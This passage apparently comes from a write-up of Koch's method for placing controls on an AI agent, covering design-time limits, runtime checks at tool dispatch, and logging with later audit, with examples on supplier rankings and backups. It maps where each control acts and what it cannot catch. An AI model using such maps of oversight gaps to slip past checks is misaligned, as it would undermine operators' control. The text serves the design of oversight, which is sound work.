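| The agent may use only the systems it needs | High to medium | Limited credentials, plus checks on particular tools |
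| Supplier rankings must be fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design of the ranking, audits and human review |
| Every change must be traceable and replayable | Medium to high | Logging at runtime, with later storage and review |

Some rules, such as the fairness requirement, belong mainly in the recording layer. A single order rarely shows whether a ranking is unfair to small suppliers, but an audit of 1,000 orders might, so blocking orders one at a time would not help.

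Koch places the runtime check roughly where the harness dispatches a tool call, so the check can block the call but can't stop the model from generating it. Only the design layer reliably acts before the model writes anything, for instance by giving the agent a directory with no unapproved vendors. Koch adds that the runtime check is easier to enforce once the design has narrowed the agent's options.

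The method is untested. Its criteria can conflict, and Koch gives no weights for combining them. For example, a ban on sending emails that could damage the company's reputation is vague, but a sent email cannot be undone, so the action may still call for prevention. Koch's default is to refer unclear, high-impact cases to a person, which works only if there are few enough for people to review properly.

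Operators can also change the answers to Koch's questions. If the storage service deletes volumes permanently, the rule protecting backups needs a check before dispatch. If the service keeps deleted volumes for seven days and someone reviews the log every morning, that review may be enough for less important volumes.
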